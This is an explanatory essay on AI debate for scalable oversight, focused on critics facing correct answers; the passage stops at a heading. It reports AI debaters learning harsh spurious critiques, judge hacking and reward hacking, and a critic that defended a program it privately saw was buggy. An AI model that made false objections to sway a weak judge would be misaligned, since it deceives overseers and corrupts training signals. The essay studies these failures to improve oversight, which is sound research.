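# What AI debate critics do when an answer has no valid counterexample

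## How a critic is meant to help a weaker judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot easily check. One model, the proposer, gives an answer and argues for it. Another, the critic, examines the answer and may object to it. A judge, either a human or a model weaker than the two debaters, reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the answer. The method is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise systems that can do more than their supervisors.

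When an answer is wrong, the critic's job is to find the mistake and show it to the judge. But if the proposer submits a correct proof, there is no mistake to find. A critic that is rewarded only when the judge rejects the proof can then either concede and earn nothing, or object anyway in case the judge can't tell that the objection is false. If this works often enough, the supervisor learns very little from a rejection, and the proposer loses reward despite doing honest work.

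### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the original scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They start from the fact that judging is often easier than doing, as when someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise one. On harder tasks judging fails too, because an answer can contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to see. In *Writeup*, which covers research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

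As a remedy, Irving and colleagues proposed training models to point out flaws as well as give answers. An alleged flaw may be as hard to assess as the answer, but a false allegation has a flaw of its own, which the other side can point out. Each reply can be challenged in the same way until the dispute reaches a statement that the judge can check.

In the basic zero-sum game, two debaters see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The debaters may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a falsehood. Several later experiments assigned the debaters opposing answers, so one had to argue for a wrong answer. The 2026 studies described below instead use a single answer, with one model as proposer and the other as critic.

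The case for debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if it is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone). They write that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

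The example of a disputed proof shows how a false objection is supposed to fail. The proof is thousands of pages long and belongs to a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic claims that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. The proposer replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and the dispute narrows to one small inference. By then the critic has accepted that object A is the "left adjoint" of object B, that B is unique, and that left adjoints are unique, yet it still denies that A is unique. A judge who has no idea what a left adjoint is can see that this denial contradicts what the critic has just accepted. The critic also cannot switch its objection to another step, because it has already claimed that this lemma is the *first* mistake.

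A counting problem from the same paper shows the mechanism more exactly. In a small version, the proposer claims that there are 25 primes up to 100, with 15 of them up to 50, which leaves 10 from 51 to 100. The critic must say which half's count is false. If the proposer had claimed 26 primes, the count for at least one half would be wrong, and the critic could trace the error to a single number by asking for a new midpoint each time. The true count has no error to find. The critic can still dispute the upper half, then the range from 76 to 100, and so on, but after about seven halvings it will be disputing whether 97 is prime, which the judge can check. Otherwise, the judge only has to add and subtract.

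Irving and colleagues generalise the point with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge that runs a fast procedure and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. For a question q, the proposer wins a two-move debate if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is an answer x such that the judge still says yes whatever objection y the critic makes. More alternating moves extend the reach of the game. A fast judge working alone can settle the problems in the class P, and a judge who checks one model's answers can settle those in NP. With a number of moves that grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

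The result must hold for whatever objection the critic raises, including spurious ones, so the proof needs a judge whom no spurious objection can sway once the proposer has replied. The theorem also lets one choose, for any such problem, a judge that makes perfect play give the right result, whereas a real supervisor has to work with the judge at hand. Irving and colleagues describe their results only as analogies. The original argument also assumed a very capable honest player. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that this player might have to simulate an exponential number of steps, and they designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

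The 2018 paper contains one small experiment, which measures how often a correct answer loses. Two debaters see a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, sees only the six pixels they reveal in turn. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a wrong digit named in advance. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images, so the attack on the true answer succeeded on about 11%. The losses were concentrated in certain pairs of digits. It was easy to persuade the judge, for example, that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect these losses occurred because a rule kept the honest debater from showing why the attack was wrong. Debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest one could not point to the black area where an 8 would have had a white stroke.

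When Barnes and colleagues had people debate tricky physics questions, honest debaters did not reliably win, contrary to what the theory suggests. This was true even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. Under the team's later, more structured rules, an argument counts as correct by default if the other side cannot show a flaw in it. This rightly protects a correct answer, but it equally protects a wrong answer whose flaw neither side can locate (an obfuscated argument).

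### Debate for judging and debate for training

Researchers use the word "debate" for two activities, and a critic that attacks correct answers does different damage in each.

A supervisor can use a debate to judge an answer without changing the models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. The proposer produced a solution, the critic declared whether it agreed, both argued their positions, and a weaker model labelled the solution correct or incorrect. If a spurious objection persuades the judge, it leads to one wrong verdict, but the critic stays the same for the next debate.

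The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate. Wells, Velja, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* because they have the impression that many readers in AI safety know the idea of making AIs debate but don't realize that the debates were meant to shape the models. After training, the model can answer without a debate, and the hope is that it has learned to give answers that would survive an attack.

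Debate training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The reward comes from the judge's verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study on mathematics problems, sampled the judge's verdict eight times for each exchange. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This reward is constant-sum, meaning that the two shares add up to 1 before penalties for faults such as exceeding a word limit. A single model played both roles under different instructions and learned from both, while the judge stayed fixed.

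In such training, only the judge's verdicts indicate whether an answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers to their problems, but in the debate runs they used them only to measure results, because a supervisor who had such answers would not need a judge. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. When they trained a proposer with no critic, its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions peaked and then fell. A critic rewarded for exposing bad solutions should make this harder, but it learns from the same fallible verdicts. If a spurious objection fools the judge, the critic earns reward and becomes more likely to make that objection again.

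In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin, Aristizabal and colleagues (2026) imitated training with fewer resources by generating several candidate outputs and using a judge to select among them. This applies some of the same pressure as training without changing any model.

Experimenters test whether the critic contributes anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no critic replies. In an early version that Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the consultant has read a short story that the judge has not, and has a 50/50 chance of having to argue for the wrong answer to a question about it. Elasky and colleagues preferred open consultancy, where the model defends the answer it gave. Beating this baseline is stronger evidence for debate, because the consultant never has to argue for an answer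 it would reject. In their training experiments, Wells and colleagues used consultancy as the expected lower bound on performance and training on the true answers as the expected upper bound.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

A judge can go wrong by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one, and a single percentage of right verdicts mixes the two. Take 100 invented answers, 60 of them correct:

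| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The false rejection rate, written P(reject \| correct), is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, here 12 out of 60, or 20%. The false acceptance rate, P(accept \| wrong), is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Many papers call a false acceptance a false positive and a false rejection a false negative.

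Studies of debate often report a summary score instead. Accuracy is a poor one, since a judge who accepted every answer in the table would be right 60% of the time. Macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues use, is the average of two scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Each score combines the share of those answers the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it gives that label. Macro-F1 here is 0.77. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use, measures how closely verdicts match the truth on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Here it is (48 × 30 − 10 × 12) / √(58 × 60 × 40 × 42), or about 0.55.

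Neither macro-F1 nor the Matthews coefficient shows how often the judge rejects correct answers, so a reader has to check the false rejection rate separately. Suppose adding an aggressive critic makes the judge reject ten more wrong answers and ten more correct ones. Accuracy stays at 78%, macro-F1 rises slightly to 0.78, and the Matthews coefficient rises to 0.64, but the false rejection rate goes from 20% to 37%.

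Elasky and colleagues report both false acceptances and false rejections. In three of their five pairings of debaters and judge, debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the false rejection rate stayed roughly the same. Debate had no measurable benefit in the other two. So a critic can help a judge catch wrong answers without leading it to reject many more correct ones, at least when nobody has trained the critic to win.

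They also argue that false acceptances are worse for training than false rejections, because a false acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds reward from good work. That seems right if only the proposer is learning. But under a constant-sum reward, the critic gains what the proposer loses, so a false rejection also trains the critic to attack correct answers.

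### The assumption about correct answers

The case for debate therefore requires assuming that when the proposer is right, the critic has nothing persuasive to say. This is easily confused with the much safer claim that the critic has no true objection that would show the answer is wrong. Whether a false objection persuades depends on the judge and on whether the proposer can reply. In the example of the disputed proof, the proposer replies as often as it needs to, but in the main experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the exchange ends after the critique, so the judge has to recognize a bad objection without the proposer's help.

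The assumption does not obviously become safer as models become more capable. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) expect judges to become more accurate as debaters improve, provided the debaters get better at refutation as well as at argument in general. A critic facing a correct answer has nothing to refute, so it can use only its general skill at argument. Wells and colleagues found that their critic learned to make harsh, spurious critiques.

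UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, states a similar dependence in its 2025 outline of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires that human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the relevant questions, and that no dishonest answer brings a debater more reward than honesty does. If a critic is rewarded as in the DeepMind experiment, its expected reward on a correct answer, ignoring penalties, is the probability that the judge rejects that answer. Conceding is then the critic's best move only if no objection it could learn to make would raise that probability.

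## Deciding what counts as a valid objection

A critic should concede only when it has no valid objection, so anyone who runs a debate first has to decide what "valid" means. The clearest valid objection is a counterexample, a specific case where a general claim fails. But counterexamples alone aren't enough to judge every answer, because some wrong answers have none, and a counterexample can refute an argument for an answer that is still correct.

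### When a single case is enough

Suppose a proposer claims that its program gives the right output on every permitted input. One input with a wrong output refutes this, however many others the program handles correctly. In logical notation, the claim is ∀x P(x), "P holds for every x", and its denial is ∃x ¬P(x), "P fails for some x". The critic only needs to supply such an x for the judge to check, and does not need to explain the bug or write a better program.

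Refuting an existence claim takes the critic much more work. The denial of ∃x P(x) is ∀x ¬P(x), a claim about every case, so it isn't enough to show that some candidates fail. To refute "some whole number has a square equal to 2", a critic has to argue that 0 and 1 have squares below 2 and that every larger number has a square of at least 4. If there are only a few candidates, the critic can check them all.

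A claim that something does *not* exist is a claim about all cases, so it can have counterexamples. For example, a single 490 km route that visits every city would disprove the claim "No route visits every city in under 500 km."

Many answers combine both kinds. "The shortest solution takes 12 moves" means that some 12-move solution exists and that no shorter one does. A critic can refute the second half by showing a solution in 11 moves. To refute the first half, it must show that every sequence of 12 moves fails. If the proposer wrote out its sequence, the critic can check it, but even if that sequence contains a mistake, a different 12-move sequence might work.

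Other answers are about a single case rather than a general claim, so they can't have a counterexample. In the visual puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, a model sees a few worked examples, infers a rule and answers with one predicted output grid. The rule is a general claim, so a single worked example that it gets wrong refutes it, but the predicted grid could still be right by luck.

### Four situations a critic can face

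| Situation | Example | What an honest critic can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and argument both right | A correct program with a correct explanation | "I found nothing wrong", with a list of what it checked |
| Answer right, argument flawed | 16/64 = 1/4 "because the 6s cancel" | "This step is invalid, but I have no objection to the answer" |
| Answer wrong, counterexample findable | A program that fails on a small input | "On this input the program prints 5 and should print 3" |
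| Answer wrong, no counterexample anyone can produce | A program that fails on one input out of 2⁶⁴ | "I found nothing wrong", or "the argument leaves this step unsupported" |

The critic may say the same thing in the first and last rows. A critic that tests a million inputs and reports that it found no failure is being honest about its search. Saying that the program has no errors would be a claim about all inputs, which needs its own proof. A concession is therefore some evidence that an answer is correct, and the evidence is stronger if the critic was likely to find any error that existed.

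The last row covers wrong answers that the critic cannot truthfully claim to have refuted. The failing input may be too rare to find, the answer may be an existence claim that nobody knows how to refute, or the error may be in an argument too long for either side to search.

A critic can raise an invalid objection without intending to deceive. In one of the programming debates, the critic traced a correct program by hand but skipped a line that reduces a counter at the end of each loop. It reported that the program printed −1 where it should have printed 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. Running the program would have shown that it printed 3.

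### The tree problem

A programming task called "Construct a tree" shows a counterexample at work. The program receives two numbers, n and s. It must build a rooted tree with n vertices whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if there isn't one. The subtree of a vertex consists of that vertex and everything below it. (The task also asks for as little branching as possible, which doesn't matter here.)

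The root's subtree contains all n vertices. Each of the other n − 1 vertices has a subtree of size at least 1, since it contains the vertex itself. The sum is therefore at least

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1,

and a star, in which every other vertex hangs directly from the root, reaches this minimum. But the proposer's program rejected a sum as too small only when s < n. Every s from n to 2n − 2 got through, although no such tree exists.

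When n = 3 and s = 3, the test 3 < 3 is false, so the program continues. It prints "Yes" and attaches vertices 2 and 3 to the root. The subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5 instead of 3. Because the program printed its tree, the judge can see the mistake by adding three numbers, without using the formula 2n − 1. If the program had printed only "Yes", the critic would have had to prove that no tree has sum 3. That is still easy for three vertices, since the only possible shapes are a star with sum 5 and a chain with sum 6.

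Without a critic, the judge went through the three sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. After the debate, it rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with raising the lower bound, but the full transcript in their appendix shows that the critic had officially agreed with the program. The critic's private reasoning then leaked into its first speech, where it worked out the 2n − 1 bound and saw that the program would fail on n = 2, s = 2. It recalled an instruction to keep defending its original position, and argued that the program was correct. The judge came up with the case n = 3, s = 3 itself, perhaps helped by the leaked reasoning.

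This critic had a valid objection, but the debate's rules discouraged the critic from raising it. Letting critics change their minds would remove that obstacle.

The program has a second bug that nobody in the debate mentioned. On n = 3, s = 6, it makes vertex 3 its own parent. The judge didn't need to know this, because one counterexample had already refuted the claim.

### The n = 0 case

Elasky and colleagues use another task, "Blocked Points", to show how a valid objection can be wasted. The task uses a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, where a point is special if its distance from the origin is at most n. The goal is to block as few points as possible so that every walk in unit steps from a special point to a non-special one hits a blocked point. The sample answers are 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3.

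The proposer's program starts with m = 1, doubles m until it is at least n, and prints 4m. According to the paper, this is correct for every n from 1 up but fails at n = 0, where it prints 4 instead of 1. n = 0 is a valid input because the original problem, from the contest site Codeforces, allows any n from 0 to 40 million. By this account, the critic was right to object that the program fails at n = 0, and the judge dismissed the objection without checking, citing a special case for n = 0 that was not in the code.

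The transcript contradicts that account as well. The program shown to the judge has a special case that prints 1 when n = 0. The critic wrongly claimed that the program prints 4n, and hence 0 when n = 0, so the judge was right to reject the objection.

The program is still wrong, and n = 4 is a counterexample. The program prints 16, but the correct answer is at least 20. The special point (0, 4) has the non-special neighbour (0, 5), and likewise (1, 3) has (1, 4), (2, 3) has (2, 4), (3, 2) has (4, 2), and (3, 1) has (4, 1). Rotating these five pairs by quarter turns gives 20 pairs with no point in common. At least one point in each pair must be blocked, or a single step would lead out of the special region.

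This refutation needs both a counterexample and a general argument. The single case n = 4 refutes the claim that the program works for every n. But showing that 16 is wrong for n = 4 requires the pairing argument, which rules out every possible set of 16 blocked points.

Nobody in the debate raised n = 4. The critic accepted the proposer's formula as proven and objected only that the program did not implement it. The judge's table of checks included the three sample answers, which the program gets right. The only input above 3 that the judge tried was n = 10, and the judge took the "expected" answer of 64 from the same formula, so that check compared the program with the formula and not with the problem. A critic scored only on whether it agreed or disagreed would get full marks here for a false objection.

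### Correct answers with bad reasoning

In the second row of the table, the critic can have a counterexample to the argument but not to the answer. Suppose the argument is that 16/64 equals 1/4 because one can cancel matching digits. By that rule, 13/39 should equal 1/9, but it equals 1/3. This refutes the rule, although 16/64 does equal 1/4.

In pilot debates on mathematics for *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that models often reached correct final answers through illogical steps. This was a problem because the judge was supposed to vote only on the final answer. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the team collected olympiad problems released in the previous few months, but the models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. The team concluded that the written reasoning did not reflect how the models reached their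 answers.

Using new problems makes simple memorisation less likely, but it doesn't show how the models reached their answers. A model might have spotted a pattern in small cases, or reasoned correctly but written up its reasoning badly. In either case, a critic that refutes a step in the write-up may not have found a flaw in the method that produced the answer.

The flaw can also be an omission. In one pilot, the task was to find the largest value of a ratio over concave sequences (roughly, sequences whose successive differences never increase). The proposer asserted that a straight-line sequence was the extreme case and computed the ratio for it, which gave the correct final number. The critic accepted that assertion, the difficult part of the problem, and then checked the arithmetic.

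Elasky and colleagues took this as a reason not to use mathematics graded by final answer in their main experiments. In a June 2026 rewrite of the same post, they added such problems and found that debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs of models. Criticism of unreliable reasoning can apparently still help a judge grade answers, even if it doesn't prove whether they are correct.

### Grading the answer or the argument

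Suppose an answer claims that 16/64 = 1/4 because the 6s cancel, and a critic objects that the 6s don't cancel. Whether the objection is valid depends on what the judge has to grade. The judge should reject the argument if grading the reasoning, but should accept the answer if grading only the answer, because 16/64 does equal 1/4.

There are good reasons both for and against counting bad reasoning as a valid objection when the answer is correct. Someone who only needs the answer can use it even if the explanation is bad. But in training, a reward for the final answer also reinforces the steps that led to it, so the model may learn to write nonsense that happens to reach the correct answer. And in research or long-term planning, there may be no known answer to compare with, so the argument is the main thing to judge.

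The instruction also has to match how the experimenter counts mistakes. Suppose 15 out of 60 correct answers come with broken arguments, and a judge told to grade arguments rejects exactly those 15. If the experimenter scores the judge only on whether it accepts correct final answers, its false rejection rate is 25%, even though it followed its instruction exactly. A judge that ignores the reasoning would look flawless by the same measure while approving 15 bad arguments.

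The proposer, critic and judge need the same instruction about what counts as a valid objection. In the mathematics pilots, the proposer was told to show its steps and the critic to review the solution, but the judge voted on the final answer. A critic that followed its instructions could easily spend its whole speech on something that didn't affect the verdict.

A rubric allows partial credit by splitting a solution into items that the judge marks separately. For the concave sequences, one item might be "shows that no other sequence gives a larger ratio", and another "computes the ratio correctly". The critic can then truthfully say that the solution has not earned the first item without claiming that the final number is wrong, and the proposer keeps its credit for the second. Elasky and colleagues favour rubrics for the next round of mathematics experiments because each item is a local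 claim that a judge can check.

Someone has to write a rubric for every problem, and an unusual but valid proof may not contain the steps the rubric lists. A critic could then attack a correct solution for omitting a lemma it didn't need. This is less likely when a rubric item names a result to establish than when it prescribes a method.

### Objections that aren't counterexamples

In the programming debates, the judge's instructions allowed it to reject a program only for "a concrete failing input with a traced wrong output", not for a general suspicion about the structure of the code. This standard suits programs, which are supposed to work on every input, and it stops critics from winning with vague complaints.

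Even so, requiring a concrete counterexample does not guarantee that it is real. In one debate, both sides rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge overruled them, claiming that an index of −1 would overwrite the last entry of a list. The line above excluded that index. Elasky and colleagues suspected that their instructions encouraged such invented errors. When they removed the clauses on scepticism and proof, however, the judge's macro-F1 in those debates rose only from 0.83 to 0.85, so the wording was probably not the main cause.

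Requiring every objection to include a failing case would be too strict for most arguments outside programming. A proof with a missing step may have no failing case, because the statement it tries to prove could be true. The critic can still object that the proof doesn't establish the statement, and that objection is valid if the judge is grading the proof.

A critic can also object to an unsupported assumption. In a problem about handing out candy to 25 students, the proposer took the phrase "regardless of how many questions" to mean that the students could be divided up in any way, and calculated 300. The critic praised the arithmetic, but the official answer was different. Even without knowing the right answer, the critic could have objected that the result depended on this reading and that the proposer hadn't justified it.

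In one visual puzzle, a critic set itself too high a standard for this kind of objection. The proposer's 20 × 20 grid contained the whole input twice, in opposite corners. The critic noticed that a worked example of the same size had no second copy, but dropped the point because it could not say what any particular cell should contain instead. The judge picked the point up, found that each of the five worked examples contained the input exactly once, and rejected the grid, which had 165 wrong cells. A pattern in five examples is evidence rather than proof, and the judge was only about 70% confident. But the objection was good, and a critic that must supply the right answer before objecting will stay silent about many real errors.

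A question can also be ambiguous, in which case a critic may raise a true objection to a reasonable answer. Elasky and colleagues found many such cases in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. One task was to produce a series covering a range of days, including both the first and the last. There are ten days from 1 to 10 January, but a solution had to return nine to pass the hidden test. A critic could correctly predict that a ten-day solution would fail the test, even though it followed the instructions.

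The researchers' review, carried out largely by language models, flagged at least one problem in 646 of the tasks. In earlier experiments on this set, judges shown a debate accepted 90% of the answers that the tests marked as wrong, compared with 30% for judges shown only the answer. The researchers attribute this mainly to faulty tasks and tests. If so, many of the judges' apparent mistakes were reasonable, because the programs they accepted were reasonable.

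The team told its judges to accept any defensible reading of an ambiguous question, so an objection that rests on ambiguity is valid only if the answer is wrong on every defensible reading. When the readings conflict and nobody can fix the wording, dropping the question is better than making the critic guess which reading the test uses. The team removed four tasks for this reason.

### Telling a material gap from a nitpick

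While repairing BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues sorted the flaws in its tasks by their effect on the verdict. A flaw was major if a solution that met the specification would fail, or if two reasonable readings led to opposite verdicts. If it might confuse a reader but left the verdict unchanged, it was minor. The same idea gives a test for objections: *suppose the objection is true and the proposer adds nothing to its answer. Does the verdict have to change?*

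The critic should therefore say which part of the graded claim depends on the point it disputes. "The variable names are confusing" is not a valid objection to a program judged on its output, because the names don't affect the output. The tree program's failure on n = 3, s = 3 is a valid objection, because the task allows that input and the output is wrong. The proposer in that debate urged the judge not to dwell on "hypothetical boundary inputs", and the judge had instructions to disregard contrived corner cases. Either could lead the judge to excuse a real bug. The input range stated in the task is a better guide to which failures count than whether an input seems contrived.

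Every written proof leaves something out, so for a missing step, the test must also consider what it would take to fill the gap. If the critic could fill it in a line or two from what the proposer has already established, the omission is a nitpick, and a critic that knows the missing line is not being honest when it calls the conclusion unsupported. If filling the gap would take most of the work the problem asked for, the gap is material. The claim about concave sequences was material in this sense, because only arithmetic remained after it. Cases in between depend on the reader, so the judge's instructions should specify how much a solution may take for granted.

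The test measures whether an objection would matter if it were true, so a false objection can pass. In another puzzle, a critic claimed that a cell in the proposer's grid held a 7, a value that never appeared in the worked examples' outputs. A 7 would have made the answer wrong, but the cell held a 6.

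## Paying a critic that finds nothing wrong

Whether training teaches a critic to concede when it has no valid objection depends on what a concession earns compared with a false objection.

### What a constant-sum reward pays for

Take a correct answer, and a critic whose reward is the share of judge votes that reject it. Let R₀ be the probability that a vote rejects the answer after the critic concedes, and R₁ the probability after some particular objection. The critic can expect R₀ from conceding and R₁ from objecting, so it does better to object whenever

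R₁ > R₀.

Nothing in this condition refers to whether the objection is true, and an objection that fails costs the critic nothing.

Suppose the judge votes eight times, as in the DeepMind experiment. If the critic concedes and no vote rejects the answer, it earns 0. If a nitpick sways one vote, the critic earns 1/8, or 0.125, and the proposer drops from 1 to 0.875. During training, Kenton and colleagues sampled several critiques of the same solution, so a nitpick that earned 0.125 could outscore concessions that earned 0. Their critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles occasionally earned it a fraction of the reward but rarely won a majority of the votes.

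Giving the whole reward to the majority side would nearly eliminate such small gains. If each vote independently has a one-in-eight chance of going against the answer, five or more of the eight will do so only about once in 800 debates. But a majority rule increases the reward for persuasive spurious objections. A critic whose objection sways each vote with probability 0.75 would receive about 0.89 on average instead of 0.75.

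If the judge merely ignores spurious objections, then R₁ = R₀ and the critic has no reason to prefer conceding. Conceding earns a strictly higher reward only if a spurious objection leaves the judge *more* willing to accept the answer than a concession does. That is odd to want from a judge, since a concession by a competent critic is evidence that the answer is correct. A judge that takes this evidence seriously will reject fewer answers after a concession, which lowers R₀ and makes conceding even less rewarding.

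The same reward works well on wrong answers. A valid objection earns the critic a reward if it raises the chance of rejection at all, so the critic should mention even a flaw that the judge will probably not understand.

In a blog post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic will attack correct answers. They use only the proposer's first response after training, so they mostly don't care what the critic does as long as the proposer improves. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not it is true, and they consider a critic that lies to be working correctly. On this view, the proposer has to write solutions that survive unfair attacks as well as fair ones, and the critic doesn't need to concede.

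Someone who wants concessions could give the critic a fixed reward for them, say 0.2. A nitpick worth 0.125 would then no longer be worth making. But if the rewards must still add up to 1, the proposer can earn at most 0.8 for a correct answer that the critic honestly accepts. The critic would also get the 0.2 for conceding when the answer is wrong, so a critic with a valid but difficult objection that would sway only 15% of the votes would do better to concede. The fixed reward works only if it is higher than what the best spurious objection earns and lower than what the weakest valid objection earns. If some spurious objections persuade the judge more often than some valid ones do, no fixed reward can meet both conditions.

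The charge to the proposer disappears if the two rewards no longer have to add up to a constant.

### Demski's scoring rule

The alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a game of this kind in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. One player opens with a proposal, and then the two take turns. After each turn, the debate may stop at random, and it also stops when neither player has more to say. The judge scores each new statement as if nobody were going to refute it:

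- A player gets +1 for a statement that seems to refute the previous one decisively.
- The player whose statement it seems to refute gets −2.
- A concession or an unconvincing statement earns 0.

The scores accumulate over the debate, and there is no final verdict to win.

In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they have found. The first AI recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first AI replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would hardly touch the donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first AI gets +1 and the second gets −2. The second AI then concedes, and both finish on −1. If it had conceded at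 the start, both would have finished on 0.

A proposer with a correct answer therefore loses nothing when the critic concedes. A critic that has already lied also has no reason to keep lying, because under cumulative scoring each further lie risks another −2, however badly the critic has done so far. In a debate with one verdict at the end, by contrast, a losing player may as well try anything that gives it a slim chance.

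The penalty has to be larger than the gain because the debate might stop before the other player can reply. Suppose a false objection is certain to convince the judge, and the proposer is certain to refute it if the debate continues. Let e be the probability that the debate stops first. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1, the critic's expected reward for lying is 1 − (1 − e) = e, compared with 0 for conceding. With a penalty of 2, it is 1 − 2(1 − e), which is negative if e is below one half. If the debate has a 10% chance of stopping, the expected reward for lying is 0.1 under the smaller penalty and −0.8 under the larger one.

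Real objections are less certain. Let p be the probability that an objection convinces the judge, and q the probability that the other player then makes a reply that seems to refute it. If the critic plans to concede after that, its expected score for objecting is

p × 1 + q × (−2) = p − 2q.

The critic should object when p > 2q and concede when p < 2q. q already includes the chance that the debate stops early, since a player that never gets to reply can't refute anything.

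Here is how the rule works out for four invented cases:

| Case | p | q | p − 2q | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, false objection that is easy to refute | 0.6 | 0.8 | −1.0 | Concede |
| Wrong answer, clear error | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Object |
| Wrong answer, error that is hard to explain | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | Concede |
| Correct answer, false objection that is hard to refute | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Object |

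The first two cases come out as intended. In the first, a constant-sum reward would still have favoured the false objection if even one vote in eight went against the answer after the proposer's reply. The last two come out wrong because p and q measure what convinces the judge, and truth matters only if it affects them. In the third, the critic knows about a real error and says nothing.

Demski's requirement is roughly that lying must be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, and preferably much more. This must hold even between the easiest lie and the hardest true refutation, because a player can choose which lies to tell.

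The players' expectations about each other also affect q. If false replies rarely work, a proposer will usually concede to a true objection, so the critic can object to errors without much risk. But if players find lies hard to refute and mostly don't try, q is also low for false objections, so the critic can make them safely.

### If false refutations are always available

The scoring rule rests on Demski's assumption that every bad argument has a "defeater" (an explanation that defeats it) that the judge will accept. He assumes the same about bad defeaters, and about bad replies to those, at every level of the debate. He adapted this from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome violates a person's values, someone could always explain to that person why.

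The judge can still make serious mistakes under this assumption. Demski imagines someone who wants a short route for a travelling salesman and approves any route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distance. Such a judge is easy to fool, but will correct the mistake after a good enough explanation. The debate is meant to ensure that somebody has a reason to give it.

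If both players make only honest arguments and otherwise concede, neither gains by switching to a lie, because the other would refute it at once. Honesty is then an equilibrium in the sense used earlier. But this assumes only that bad arguments have refutations that convince the judge. Good arguments might also have convincing refutations, though these would be false.

In that case, honesty can still be an equilibrium. A player that expects honest opponents should argue honestly, since an honest opponent concedes to a good argument and refutes a bad one. But a player that doesn't know whether its opponents are honest can't tell whether a true statement is safer than a false one, because an opponent could attack either successfully. The game may then have several equilibria, and the scoring rule doesn't ensure that training reaches the honest one.

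The game comes to resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player can take +1 at any time by inflicting −2 on its opponent, but both do better if neither does. Unlike in the usual version, the players take turns and either can quit. Demski points out that a player who distrusts its opponent should quit as early as possible to avoid another −2.

A critic's early concession is hard to interpret. Critics concede early both when everyone is honest and there is nothing to refute, and when they have found an error but expect a dishonest reply. A supervisor who sees only that most debates end in a quick concession can't tell which of these happened.

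Early concessions also leave little to train on. If critics concede immediately in 950 of 1,000 debates, at most 50 contain an objection, and only those can give the proposer practice at refuting false ones. But critics' honesty depends on proposers being good at this. If proposers get worse through lack of practice, q falls and false objections become worthwhile again. Demski thinks the shortage need not slow training much, since a critic has a reason to object whenever the proposer plays badly. That helps with bad proposals, but it gives the proposer no practice at defending good ones.

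He also thought that scoring each statement separately had an advantage for training. A statement's score depends only on the judge's reaction and the next reply, so one could train a model to optimize for those alone, without planning how to steer the rest of the debate. He did not claim to have a training procedure that would find the honest equilibrium.

### Kovarik's case for a zero-sum game

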